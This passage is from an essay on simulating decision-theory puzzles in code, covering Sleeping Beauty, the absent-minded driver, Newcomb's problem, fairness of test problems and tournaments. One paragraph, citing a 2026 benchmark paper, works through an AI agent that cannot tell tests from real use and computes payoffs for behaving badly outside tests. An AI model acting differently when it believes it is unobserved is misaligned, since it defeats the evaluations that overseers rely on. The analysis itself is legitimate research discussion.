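The last row is close to the "Monty Fall" variant, where the host opens a door by accident. In the second row, switching still wins 600 of the 900 games overall, because a host who opens the right door reveals that the car is on the left. People who disagree about these numbers can find the line of code they disagree about and settle the dispute by agreeing on it.

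### Two correct counts for Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. At each awakening they ask for her credence, or degree of belief, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3.

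```
per_experiment, per_awakening = [], []
for n in range(1000):
    coin = random.choice(["heads", "tails"])
    days = ["Mon"] if coin == "heads" else ["Mon", "Tue"]
    per_experiment.append(coin == "heads")
    for day in days:
        per_awakening.append(coin == "heads")
```

In a typical run of 1,000 experiments, 500 coins land heads and 500 land tails. The heads experiments contain 500 awakenings and the tails experiments contain 1,000. Heads therefore has a frequency of 500/1,000 = 1/2 per experiment and 500/1,500 = 1/3 per awakening. The forum post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* reports 50.2% per experiment and 33.2% per awakening from 100,000 simulated experiments.

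Both counts are correct, since they describe the same coins and the same awakenings. But Beauty's credence is a belief she holds at one awakening, and the log doesn't determine which frequency it should match. A thirder thinks it should match the frequency among awakenings she can't tell apart from this one, while a halfer thinks it should match the frequency among coin tosses. The post treats the thirder's answer as silly and points out that Monty Hall's 2/3 is a frequency of actual wins. However, the Monty Hall contestant makes one final choice per game, so counting by game and counting by choice give the same result, and the case can't show which count to use when they differ.

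### Attempts to settle the matter by code

*Sleeping Julia* began as an attempt to prove the halfer position with a simulation and ended up supporting the thirder position. The program records Beauty's bet once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so a bet on heads wins a third of the time. The post concedes that halfers would be right if we counted experiments instead of bets. It then derives 1/3 from Bayes' theorem by setting the probability that Beauty wakes to 1.5.

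Readers objected that a probability can't exceed one. The 1.5 is the average number of awakenings per experiment, and nobody disputed that dividing by it gives the share of awakenings that follow heads. One reply in *Sleeping Julia* says the question was always whether the code was a good interpretation of the problem, not what the code did.

In *Let's Make a Deal*, Woodcock (2025) argues that one simulation covers both Monty Hall and Sleeping Beauty, so anyone who accepts the standard answer to Monty Hall should be a thirder. In this version, a die roll places a car, a "Monday" goat and a "Tuesday" goat behind three doors. If the contestant picks door A and the host opens door B, the die must have landed on 1, 5 or 6. These correspond to tails on Monday, tails on Tuesday and heads on Monday, and each has probability 1/3.

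The arithmetic is right, but each roll produces only one of the three cases, whereas tails leads to both a Monday and a Tuesday awakening. The die therefore represents drawing one awakening at random from equally likely possibilities. Halfers deny that Beauty's situation is like that. Woodcock acknowledges that the die version leaves out time and the number of questions, but replies that Beauty can't perceive the order of her awakenings.

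Di Lavore and colleagues use a problem they consider equivalent, the Sailor's Child. A sailor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child in each of two ports, A and B. If it lands heads, he has one child, in whichever port a guidebook lists first. A child in port A wonders whether she is the only one. The program assigns probability 1/4 to each combination of coin and guidebook, then observes that port A has a child. This removes the case of heads with port B listed first, leaving 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the probability that she is the only child is 1/3. Without the observation, the probability of heads is 1/2.

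A halfer can accept this program and still answer 1/2 for Beauty by denying that the two stories are equivalent. Port A might have had no child, so finding one there is ordinary evidence, but Beauty was certain to wake whichever way the coin landed.

The code that simulates the world can also contain an assumption about sampling. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey* considers a version without memory loss, in which heads creates one Beauty, in Room 1, and tails creates two, in Rooms 1 and 2. On tails, the program picks one room at random and calls it `my_room`. In 1,000 runs, it records Room 1 500 times with heads and about 250 times with tails, so a Beauty who learns that she is in Room 1 should apparently have 2/3 confidence in heads. A commenter objected that both rooms are occupied after tails, and that picking one builds in the author's assumption. If the program records every occupant, Room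 1 has 500 after heads and 500 after tails, and the answer is 1/2.

*Sleeping Julia* reports that academics consider the problem solved in the thirders' favour. Thirders seem to be in the majority, but the argument continues. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) offers a new argument against halfers and responds to a 2025 defence of their position.

### How the betting rule changes the best bet

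Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If Beauty can buy one at each awakening and always does, she buys 1,500 tickets in 1,000 experiments. They cost $900 and 1,000 of them pay out, so she gains $100. If the experimenters count only one purchase per experiment, she spends $600 and collects $500, so she loses $100. She should pay up to about 67 cents a ticket if every purchase counts, and up to 50 cents if only one per experiment does.

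These prices depend on her decision theory as well as her credence in tails, so we can't infer her credence from the prices alone. When the experimenters sell a ticket at each awakening, a CDT agent considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. An EDT agent takes buying now as evidence that she also buys at any other awakening, so she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails.

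| Her credence in heads | Most a CDT agent will pay | Most an EDT agent will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| 1/3 | 67 cents | 80 cents |

A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT place the same bets, and both do as well as possible. Agents with the other two pairings of credence and decision theory refuse profitable tickets or buy losing ones. Winning money in a simulation therefore can't show that Beauty has the right credence. A search over policies also arrives at 67 cents without using a credence, because the program calls her policy once after heads and twice after tails.

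*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) analyses a tree with the same shape as Beauty's. It describes two rules for forming beliefs. The first gives each of the three awakenings probability 1/3, and the second gives 1/2 to the heads awakening and 1/4 to each tails awakening. Under the second rule, an agent who considers each bet separately will accept one that pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. If she gets the offer at every awakening, she is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a sort of "money pump", but an EDT agent with the same beliefs would refuse the bet.

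Some respondents to *Sleeping Julia* conclude that Beauty's probability has no meaning apart from a particular decision. Another replies that she can ask ordinary factual questions, such as what she would see if she looked at a calendar. Someone who thinks she should have a definite belief about what the calendar would show won't accept a list of ticket prices as the answer.

### The absent-minded driver

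In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver's choice affects how many times he has to choose. The road has two junctions, which he can't tell apart. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1.

```
def drive(policy):
    if policy() == "exit": return 0
    if policy() == "exit": return 4
    return 1
```

If the policy continues with probability *p* at each junction, its expected payoff is

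4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The driver's expected payoff is largest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which yields 4/3. Always continuing yields only 1. This calculation assumes that the two calls draw separate random numbers. If they shared one draw, as they would with Church's `mem`, the driver could never continue once and then exit, and his best expected payoff would be 1.

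Everyone accepts this calculation for a driver who is planning his trip in advance. The dispute is about what he should think when he reaches a junction. In 900 trips with the best plan, he arrives at the first junction 900 times and at the second 600 times. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore find it natural for him to be 60% confident that he is at the first. If he can now choose a new *p* for this junction and any later one, he expects

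0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

This is largest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps the plan. He therefore wants to change the plan, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn.

If he does so on every trip, his average falls to 1. The forecast of 1.8 holds only if he reached this point by following the old plan, and a driver who always uses the new one reaches the second junction less often. The only rule he would keep after reconsidering it in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19.

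Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They say that the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, and should treat his behaviour at the other one as fixed. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3, as planned. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, where 0.4 is the probability that he is at the second junction. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first junction and 1 if he is at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

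This result depends on the driver being 60% confident that he is at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein's other rule for beliefs divides each trip's probability equally among the junctions reached on that trip, which makes him two-thirds confident that he is at the first. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon the plan even if he controlled only his present act.

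Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, restates the problem as a program that computes the rational strategy at each junction. The driver then has the option to replace this program with one that always continues with some other probability. A driver who expects the replacement to control later junctions too will sometimes accept. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that specific assumptions remove the paradox but see no reason why any one set of assumptions must be right.

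The forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* takes the updateless view and asks why professional theorists missed it. Under UDT, the driver evaluates whole policies using the beliefs he held before the trip, so he continues with probability 2/3, whatever his confidence about which junction he has reached.

### Optimal plans and plans that survive one change

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the first benchmark suite for problems like the driver's. It distinguishes an optimal plan from a "CDT equilibrium", a plan the agent can't improve on by acting differently on one occasion and following the plan on all others. Every optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium, but some CDT equilibria aren't optimal.

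In one example, a tester runs an AI agent in simulations that the agent can't distinguish from real use. Good behaviour in real use is worth 1 to the agent and bad behaviour is worth 10, but bad behaviour in a test ends the game with nothing. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. Always behaving badly earns 2 on average, from the one case in five with no test. Behaving well on a single occasion would reduce this to 1.8, so always behaving badly is a CDT equilibrium. Behaving well with a probability of about 0.55 on each occasion earns 2.43 on average.

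Finding the optimal plan is computationally hard in general, so most of the algorithms that Tewolde and colleagues tested look for CDT equilibria instead. In the selected results where the researchers knew the optimum, these algorithms found it. But the researchers also constructed cases in which such algorithms do arbitrarily badly. A solver's answer to a problem with memory loss may therefore be a CDT equilibrium that is much worse than the optimum.

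### Tools that rule the problem out

The driver can pass through the same information set twice in a single trip. The same is true in Beauty's tree, where her Monday and Tuesday awakenings after tails lie on one path. Gambit can represent such a set and, since version 16.5.0, can flag it. Other tools and theories forbid such sets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assumes that players always know how many actions have come before. With that knowledge, the driver would continue at the first junction, exit at the second and collect 4.

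Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues for such a ban on principle. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first junction and neither able to control the other. If both use the same strategy, the equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the new game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no single forgetful driver can achieve, so the ban changes which results are possible.

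### Why trees handle repeated awakenings more easily

A Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables, each with a value in every run. *Implementing Decision Theory* reports finding no natural way to fit the Sleeping Beauty problem into one, because Beauty's Tuesday bet needs its own node but doesn't happen if the coin lands heads. A tree includes that choice only on the tails branch.

A network can include the Tuesday bet if the author adds a value such as "no bet" for heads. Calculations must then treat that value as the absence of a choice. This is a risk in practice, because the "empty" acts in Leike and Everitt's notebook, used for agents who had already fallen ill, changed which policy came out best.

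A harder problem is representing Beauty's act in a network. The solver evaluates an act by conditioning or intervening on a particular node, but Beauty doesn't know whether she is placing the Monday bet or the Tuesday one, so neither node represents "what I do now". The specification can include a node for her policy, with arrows to both bets, for the solver to evaluate instead. In a tree, the information set already groups her three possible awakenings and makes her choose the same way at each. The information set doesn't determine how likely she should think each awakening is, and Piccione and Rubinstein's two rules for beliefs are both compatible with the same tree.

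## What counts as winning, and which problems are fair

The dispute about Sleeping Beauty is about which occasions to count. In Newcomb's problem, each agent chooses once and everybody agrees how much money she gets, but people still disagree about which agents did well. A program that compares decision theories has to turn the payoffs into a score, and it can do this in at least three ways.

### Three scoring rules

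The first rule scores each theory by the average payoff of the agents who follow it. The second compares acts while holding fixed whatever they can't affect, such as the contents of the opaque box. The third scores a policy by the average payoff a designer could expect if she installed it before the predictor examined the agent.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) provides a general setting for the third rule. A problem contains "dependants", parts of the world that depend on the agent's policy, such as a prediction or a copy. Each dependant has a function that converts the agent's policy into the dependant's own. Each state of the world belongs to one dependant, whose policy gives the next act. The run ends at a final state, and the agent receives that state's utility. The best policy "ex ante" is the one with the highest expected utility at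 the start.

The table shows the results of all three rules on Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor and on the smoking lesion. The lesion columns use the probabilities from the original smoking program, under the assumption that the lesion influences which theory people follow.

| Scoring rule | Newcomb: one box | Newcomb: two boxes | Lesion: refrain | Lesion: smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the theory's followers | $990,000 | $11,000 | $977,000 | $664,000 |
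| Box or lesion held fixed | $1,000 less | $1,000 more | $1,000 less | $1,000 more |
| Value of the policy beforehand | $990,000 | $11,000 | $892,000 | $893,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the first and third rules favour one-boxing and the second favours two-boxing. The first and third rules differ on the lesion problem, because installing a theory in someone doesn't give her the lesion. EDT makes the better choice in both problems by the first rule, CDT by the second and FDT by the third, so the choice of rule largely determines the choice of theory.

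*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* in effect uses the third rule. It compares its agent's reward with the best possible reward at each level of predictor accuracy, and the agent reaches the optimum every time. It adds that an EDT agent would also one-box, but for the wrong reason. Both agents would get the same reward on this test, so checking that claim would require a second problem that separates them, such as the smoking lesion.

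### The argument from riches

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers leave with $979,000 more on average. Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but that this doesn't make them rational.

The reply is more persuasive in James Joyce's version of the problem, which Greene (2018) retells in *Success-First Decision Theories*. On Friday, a psychologist pays $1,000,000 into your bank account if they expect you to refuse the thousand-dollar bill they will offer you on Monday, and nothing if they expect you to accept it. Rachel accepts the bill and her friend Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would rather have been Irene's type, because then she would have had the million. But she still thinks she was right to accept, since the million wasn't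 in her account and refusing wouldn't have put it there.

Yudkowsky (2010) answers in *Timeless Decision Theory* that Rachel wishes only that she were someone who refuses the bill, and that nothing prevents her from refusing. She doesn't envy Irene's genes or way of thinking. A causal theorist can reply that refusing the bill on Monday comes too late to help Rachel.

Greene thinks causal theorists should stop saying that the problem "rewards irrationality". The psychologist pays for a predicted refusal, whatever reasoning leads to it. If accepting the bill is rational, causal theorists should simply admit that rational people end up poorer in this situation. This position is consistent, but then no comparison of average winnings could count against CDT.

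Causal theorists prefer to argue from dominance, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this argument is neutral. When an FDT agent imagines switching to two boxes, she also imagines a different prediction, so one-boxing dominates by her way of comparing acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by the utility agents tend to achieve. But this standard is no more neutral, because someone still has to decide which agents to compare and what to hold fixed.

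### Ahead in every case and behind on average

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report, Schwarz questions whether FDT agents do better. His example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where someone who sees a million in the second box gets more by following CDT than FDT.

| What the agent sees in the second box | CDT payoff | FDT payoff | How often CDT agents see it | How often FDT agents see it |
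|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% | 99% |
| Nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Average | $11,000 | $990,010 | | |

Schwarz also counts the empty box as a win for CDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version it is a tie. The predictor there considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so an FDT agent who sees an empty one also takes the thousand. Under either version, CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents whether the box is full or empty, yet they earn far less on average, as they did in Topper's simulation.

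Schwarz suggests comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". This test ignores the last two columns. He concedes that he can't prove it is the better test. A commenter objects that with a perfect predictor no CDT agent sees a full box, so CDT gets credit for a case that can't occur. Schwarz answers that he has fallible predictors in mind. With fallible predictors, the top row is possible for CDT agents but still rare.

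Blackmail follows the same pattern. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer threatens to release damaging information only if she expects the victim to pay $1,000 to stop it, and a threatened victim who refuses loses $1,000,000. Once the threat has arrived, paying is cheaper. If the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *p*, people who would pay lose *p* × $1,000 on average, and people who would refuse lose (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only if *p* is above about 99.9%. With a 99% predictor, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $990, so the third rule also favours paying.

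Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want to build agents who refuse to pay blackmailers, but he would do it by changing what the agents value. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so blackmailers would leave her alone. In his twin prisoner's dilemma, each player serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A CDT agent who cares equally about both sentences stays silent, because the total is then either two or ten years, while confessing makes it ten for certain. Changing an agent's values is a sensible way to design her, but a test then has to specify whether it counts her utility or her money, because the proud agent does well by her own values even when she is ruined.

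### Greene's experiments

Greene agrees with causal theorists that the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT. Greene's reason, unlike theirs, is that the success doesn't generalise. When the boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both and end up as poor as CDT agents. Greene wants a theory whose followers do well in both versions, and calls such theories "success-first".

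He proposes to treat decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. The experimenter describes what the agent believes, constructs a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average results. The second step is easy to overlook. Nozick said only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, so we have to assume that her confidence is justified before we can infer that one-boxers get rich.

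The experimenter must also choose what to vary. Greene argues that this choice, and not a disagreement over expected utility, divides the two sides.

| What the experimenter varies | Standard Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the prediction controlled | two boxes | two boxes |
| The act, with the prediction uncontrolled | one box | two boxes |
| The decision theory | one box | one box |

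His case for varying the theory starts from the handicaps that can make a person do badly: false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck. If we remove all of these, we would expect the people who do best to be the most rational, and it would be odd if rationality were another handicap. Rachel could reply that the experiment hasn't removed luck, because Irene had a full account and she didn't. The disagreement is then about whether being predictable as a refuser is luck or an achievement.

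Greene's approach also favors smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Neither smoking nor following a theory that recommends it causes the lesion, so people who refrain lose the pleasure and gain nothing. But the same reasoning limits his support for one-boxing. The experiment begins when the agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor made the prediction before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says the experiment would then be testing whatever produced her. FDT recommends one-boxing in that case too, as long as the prediction came from an accurate model of her reasoning.

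He considers several success-first theories and finds none entirely satisfactory. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", for example, sticks to her earlier plans. She takes one box if she planned to before the prediction was made, but takes two if nobody warned her about the prediction.

### What makes a problem fair

Someone can always invent a problem in which a given theory loses. Yudkowsky imagines an agent who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly such agents. Greene compares such a test to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who received the drug. The placebo group does better, but we can't learn anything about the drug from that result.

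Yudkowsky excludes such cases by looking at the problem's mechanism, the computation that produces each agent's outcome. In an "action-determined" problem, the only facts about the agent that the mechanism uses are the acts she has already performed. In a "decision-determined" problem, it may also use the sort of choice she makes in a decision she faces at some point in the problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor uses her choice before she acts. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems, and that the wider class of decision-determined problems is also fair because it treats everyone who makes the same choice the same way.

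A record of past results can't show that a problem is fair. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. But by coincidence, everyone who took B had a gene that made them react badly to it. People with a different gene would have been ill for only a day after taking B. Everyone who made the same choice got the same result, even though the results also depended on their genes.

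Even the original Newcomb problem fails this test. Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone expected to decide by tossing a coin, which makes the outcome depend on how the agent reaches her choice. Treating "toss a coin" as one of the available policies could restore fairness, so whether the problem is fair depends on what the program counts as a choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares later described fair problems as those where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They added that the agent's beliefs must be accurate, and reported that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Schwarz objected that "depends" can be read in different ways. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent doesn't control. An EDT supporter could read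 "depends" evidentially, and EDT would often do better than its rivals on the problems that then count as fair. Schwarz concluded that the definition favours FDT only when "depends" is read in a way that suits FDT.

### A predictor who simulates someone else

Yudkowsky's criterion faces a harder test in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner. The post begins with an obviously unfair case called Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT. It then offers problems that look fair but have much the same effect. In the first, the predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this very problem, and that it filled the opaque box only if the simulated agent took one box:

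```
def problem_1(policy):
    simulated = tdt_policy()
    opaque = 1000000 if simulated == "one" else 0
    act = policy()
    return opaque if act == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

Only the first line of the body differs in substance from `newcomb`. In `newcomb`, the predictor runs the contestant's own policy. A TDT agent reasons that her choice must match the simulated one, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the box is full and take both, for $1,001,000. Raising the amount in the transparent box to just under $1,000,000 would almost double what the others get, and the TDT agent would still take one box.

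The second problem has ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take one. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take. If boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives her a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can predict the tie and take box 1. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 1%.

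One reply is that CDT and TDT agents don't face the same problem, because a CDT agent knows that she isn't the simulation, while a TDT agent can't rule it out. Another respondent imagines "TDT-prime", TDT with a trivial change that lets its followers know they aren't the simulated agent. Those followers could take both boxes, so the extra $1,000 isn't evidence for CDT in particular.

Adding a harmless comment to TDT's code may not solve the problem, because the predictor could simulate the version with the comment, and that version would then lose. Agents who treat a comment as making them different from one another might also stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, as CliqueBot does. One respondent thinks they could avoid this because their positions match in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent sees a program that differs from her own only by a comment. In `problem_1`, by contrast,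 the simulated agent sees an exact copy of herself and the real one doesn't.

Another variant removes the suspicion that the predictor has singled out TDT. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and again fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one. These are the average payoffs to the followers of either theory:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes two |
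|---|---|---|
| This theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory takes two boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two, so TDT agents average $500,000 and CDT agents $501,000. (The discussion gives the second figure as $500,500, but the CDT agent gets the extra $1,000 however the coin lands.) CDT agents earn more than TDT agents, yet they would average $499,000 more if CDT recommended one box instead. Ranking theories by their agents' earnings therefore measures whether a theory beats its rivals, but not whether its agents do as well as they could.

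Schwarz's example Procreation has a similar structure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he wants to exist even more than he wants to avoid misery. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the son also follows FDT, he reasons that he probably wouldn't exist if FDT recommended not having children, so he has children. A CDT agent with the same father doesn't have children and has a better life. In both examples, someone else follows a particular theory, and only agents who follow the same theory regard their choice as tied to that person's.

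### Whether a program can check for fairness

Part of Yudkowsky's definition is easy to enforce in code. If the world can call the agent's policy but can't inspect its source, name or running time, it can't distinguish agents whose policies give the same answers. `newcomb` passes this check. Discrimination fails, because the program would need to check which theory the agent follows. The tournaments in which programs read each other's source would also fail.

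But `problem_1` passes, because it treats `tdt_policy` as a fixed part of the world and pays the same amount to everyone who takes the same number of boxes. To reject it, the check would have to detect that one contestant's choice is connected to that function.

No program can decide in general whether two pieces of code compute the same function. For a small problem with a few possible observations, the checker could compare all the answers, but matching answers wouldn't prove that the two programs are logically connected. A program that always defects gives the same answer as a CDT agent in the prisoner's dilemma, but the program would still defect if the agent changed her mind. Deciding which matching answers are connected requires the map of logical dependence that FDT lacks.

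A checker could instead replace the named theory with the contestant's own. `problem_1` then becomes `newcomb`, where TDT agents get $1,000,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. In the ten-box problem, no agent would have more than a 10% chance of finding the money. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar replacement for a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. They would compare her result with that of Carl, their CDT agent, in a game that punishes acting like Carl. They admit they don't know how to make such replacements in a principled and general way.

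The original `problem_1` simulates the same agent for every contestant, but after the replacement it simulates whichever contestant is facing the problem. Who wins depends on which version we choose to count as giving everyone the same problem.

### One defector among ninety-nine cooperators

A similar difficulty arises in an ordinary tournament, which may seem less contrived than a predictor who simulates a named theory. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT* discusses an example by Wei Dai. Ninety-nine agents follow a logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT and UDT, and one follows CDT. Each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against every other agent.

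Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while her partner gets nothing. The agents can't tell their opponents apart, so each makes one choice for all her matches. The LDT agents know that their choices will agree. If they cooperate, each gets 2 from 98 opponents and nothing from the CDT agent, for a total of 196. If they defected, each would get 99. So they cooperate, and the CDT agent defects against all 99 and gets 297.

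| Tournament | Each LDT agent | Each CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 LDT | 198 | |
| 99 LDT, 1 CDT | 196 | 297 |
| 51 LDT, 49 CDT | 100 | 201 |
| 50 LDT, 50 CDT | 99 | 99 |
| 100 CDT | | 99 |

When there are 51 or more LDT agents, they score higher by cooperating than by defecting. CDT agents outscore LDT agents in every mixed tournament where the LDT agents cooperate. But each player in an all-LDT tournament scores twice as much as each player in an all-CDT tournament. Which theory wins therefore depends on whether we compare agents within a mixed population or compare uniform populations with each other.

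The result also depends on the agents being unable to recognise each other. If the LDT agents could identify the defector, they would defect only against her, and each LDT agent would get 197 while she got 99. The reliable signals in Topper's simulation protected FDT agents in the same way.

Arbital gives two replies on behalf of LDT. A single agent could follow a slightly different theory, "LDT-Prime", on which she doesn't see her choice as correlated with the others' choices. She could then defect and do as well as the CDT agent, and she would do better than a CDT agent in other Newcomblike problems. So the CDT agent's advantage comes from choosing differently from the majority, not from reasoning causally.

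The second reply is that the tournament is unfair. For an exact comparison, we can give one seat to each contestant in turn and fill the others with the same 98 LDT agents. A CDT agent in that seat gets 294 and an LDT agent gets 196. The causal theorist considers this test fair because the opponents are the same. The LDT agent says that if she had defected, all her opponents would have defected too, whereas the CDT agent can defect without its opponents doing so.

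A more extreme example makes this complaint clearer. Two days ago, a predictor worked out whether LDT recommends picking up a certain $20 bill, and bombed an orphanage if it does. An LDT agent leaves the bill on the pavement, and a CDT agent takes it and laughs at her. The CDT agent thinks they had the same opportunity. The LDT agent thinks they didn't, because the bombing depended on whether LDT recommends taking the bill, not on what the CDT agent would do.

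Arbital nevertheless concedes that such examples technically refute the claim that LDT agents end up rich in every problem that is fair to CDT agents, and in some other problems too. The tournament is the more troubling example because nobody designed it to punish LDT, and it requires only that most agents reason alike and the rest reason differently from them.

### How the choice of problems changes the ranking

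Even if everyone agreed on a score and a list of fair problems, the overall ranking would depend on how much weight each problem received. For example, suppose we compare EDT and CDT on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, scoring each theory by the value of its policy beforehand. To make the stakes more comparable, suppose also that the pleasure of smoking is worth $300,000. An EDT agent still refrains, because smoking is associated with a rise of about 31 percentage points in the risk of losing $1,000,000.

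In Newcomb's problem, EDT gets $990,000 and CDT gets $11,000. In the smoking lesion, EDT gets $892,000 and CDT gets $1,192,000.

| Share of Newcomb's problems in the set | EDT average | CDT average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $941,000 | $601,500 |
| 25% | $916,500 | $896,750 |
| 10% | $901,800 | $1,073,900 |

The ranking reverses at about 23%. At the original value of $1,000 for smoking, it would reverse only if fewer than one problem in 980 were Newcomb's. The sums of money in the stories therefore act as hidden weights, although they were chosen mainly to make the examples vivid.

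One could weight problems by how often agents meet them, but people disagree about how often that happens as well. Schwarz says Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. Yudkowsky replies to this kind of objection with Parfit's hitchhiker. Real travellers partly reveal in their faces and voices whether they will pay, so on this view weak versions of Newcomb's problem are common. How much they matter depends on the stakes and on how well people read each other, and nobody can settle those questions by inspecting the code.

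A theory that comes first in every problem stays first however the problems are weighted. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, so by this score it does at least as well as both rivals in any mixture of the two problems. With a few cases like `problem_1` added, FDT would no longer come first in every problem, and its ranking could depend on the weights.

### Whether any theory can come first everywhere

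Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct, for any decision theory X, a problem that defeats it. The agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and otherwise contains $2,000.

If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X and better than some. Amending X to handle this problem produces a new theory, and the same recipe then yields a problem for that theory too.

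A causal theorist can't dismiss this case as easily as Newcomb's problem. The boxes have the same contents for every contestant, and whoever fills them needn't know which theory the contestant follows. So Rachel has no reason to envy another group's options.

Skalse considers whether the contestants face the same problem. Their situations are physically equivalent, because the same acts have the same consequences, and the agents make the same observations. But agents who know their own theories expect to make different choices, so they have different beliefs. If fairness required identical beliefs, the counterexample would fail, but so would any comparison in Newcomb's problem between EDT and CDT agents who know which theory they follow, since each could infer what is in the box. One could instead say that X's followers are right to settle for $1,000 even though others are right to take $2,000,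 but Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying they face different problems.

The result for agents that search for proofs is more encouraging. A problem is provably extensional if one can prove that any two agents who choose the same acts get the same outcome, which is a precise version of Yudkowsky's fairness. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that on every such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival of the same kind, provided UDT's proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival chooses and what outcome it gets.

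This is compatible with there being, for each theory, a problem that defeats it, because the strength needed varies with the problem. Once a programmer fixes the proof system, someone can construct a provably extensional problem on which that version of UDT fails. The theorem also applies only where the world responds to the agent's actual choice, not to what is provable about her choice. There are two simple problems of the latter kind, and no modal theory can do its best on both. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version of Newcomb's problem that MIRI's researchers tried in Haskell, where the predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box.

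## Learning algorithms and language models as test subjects

In nearly every test so far, someone wrote a decision theory into the agent's code. Most AI systems don't learn to make choices this way. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Nobody tells it how to reason about predictors, so we can put it in Newcomb's problem and see what it learns. Companies also use RL to train language models, which can both make choices and say which decision theory they prefer.

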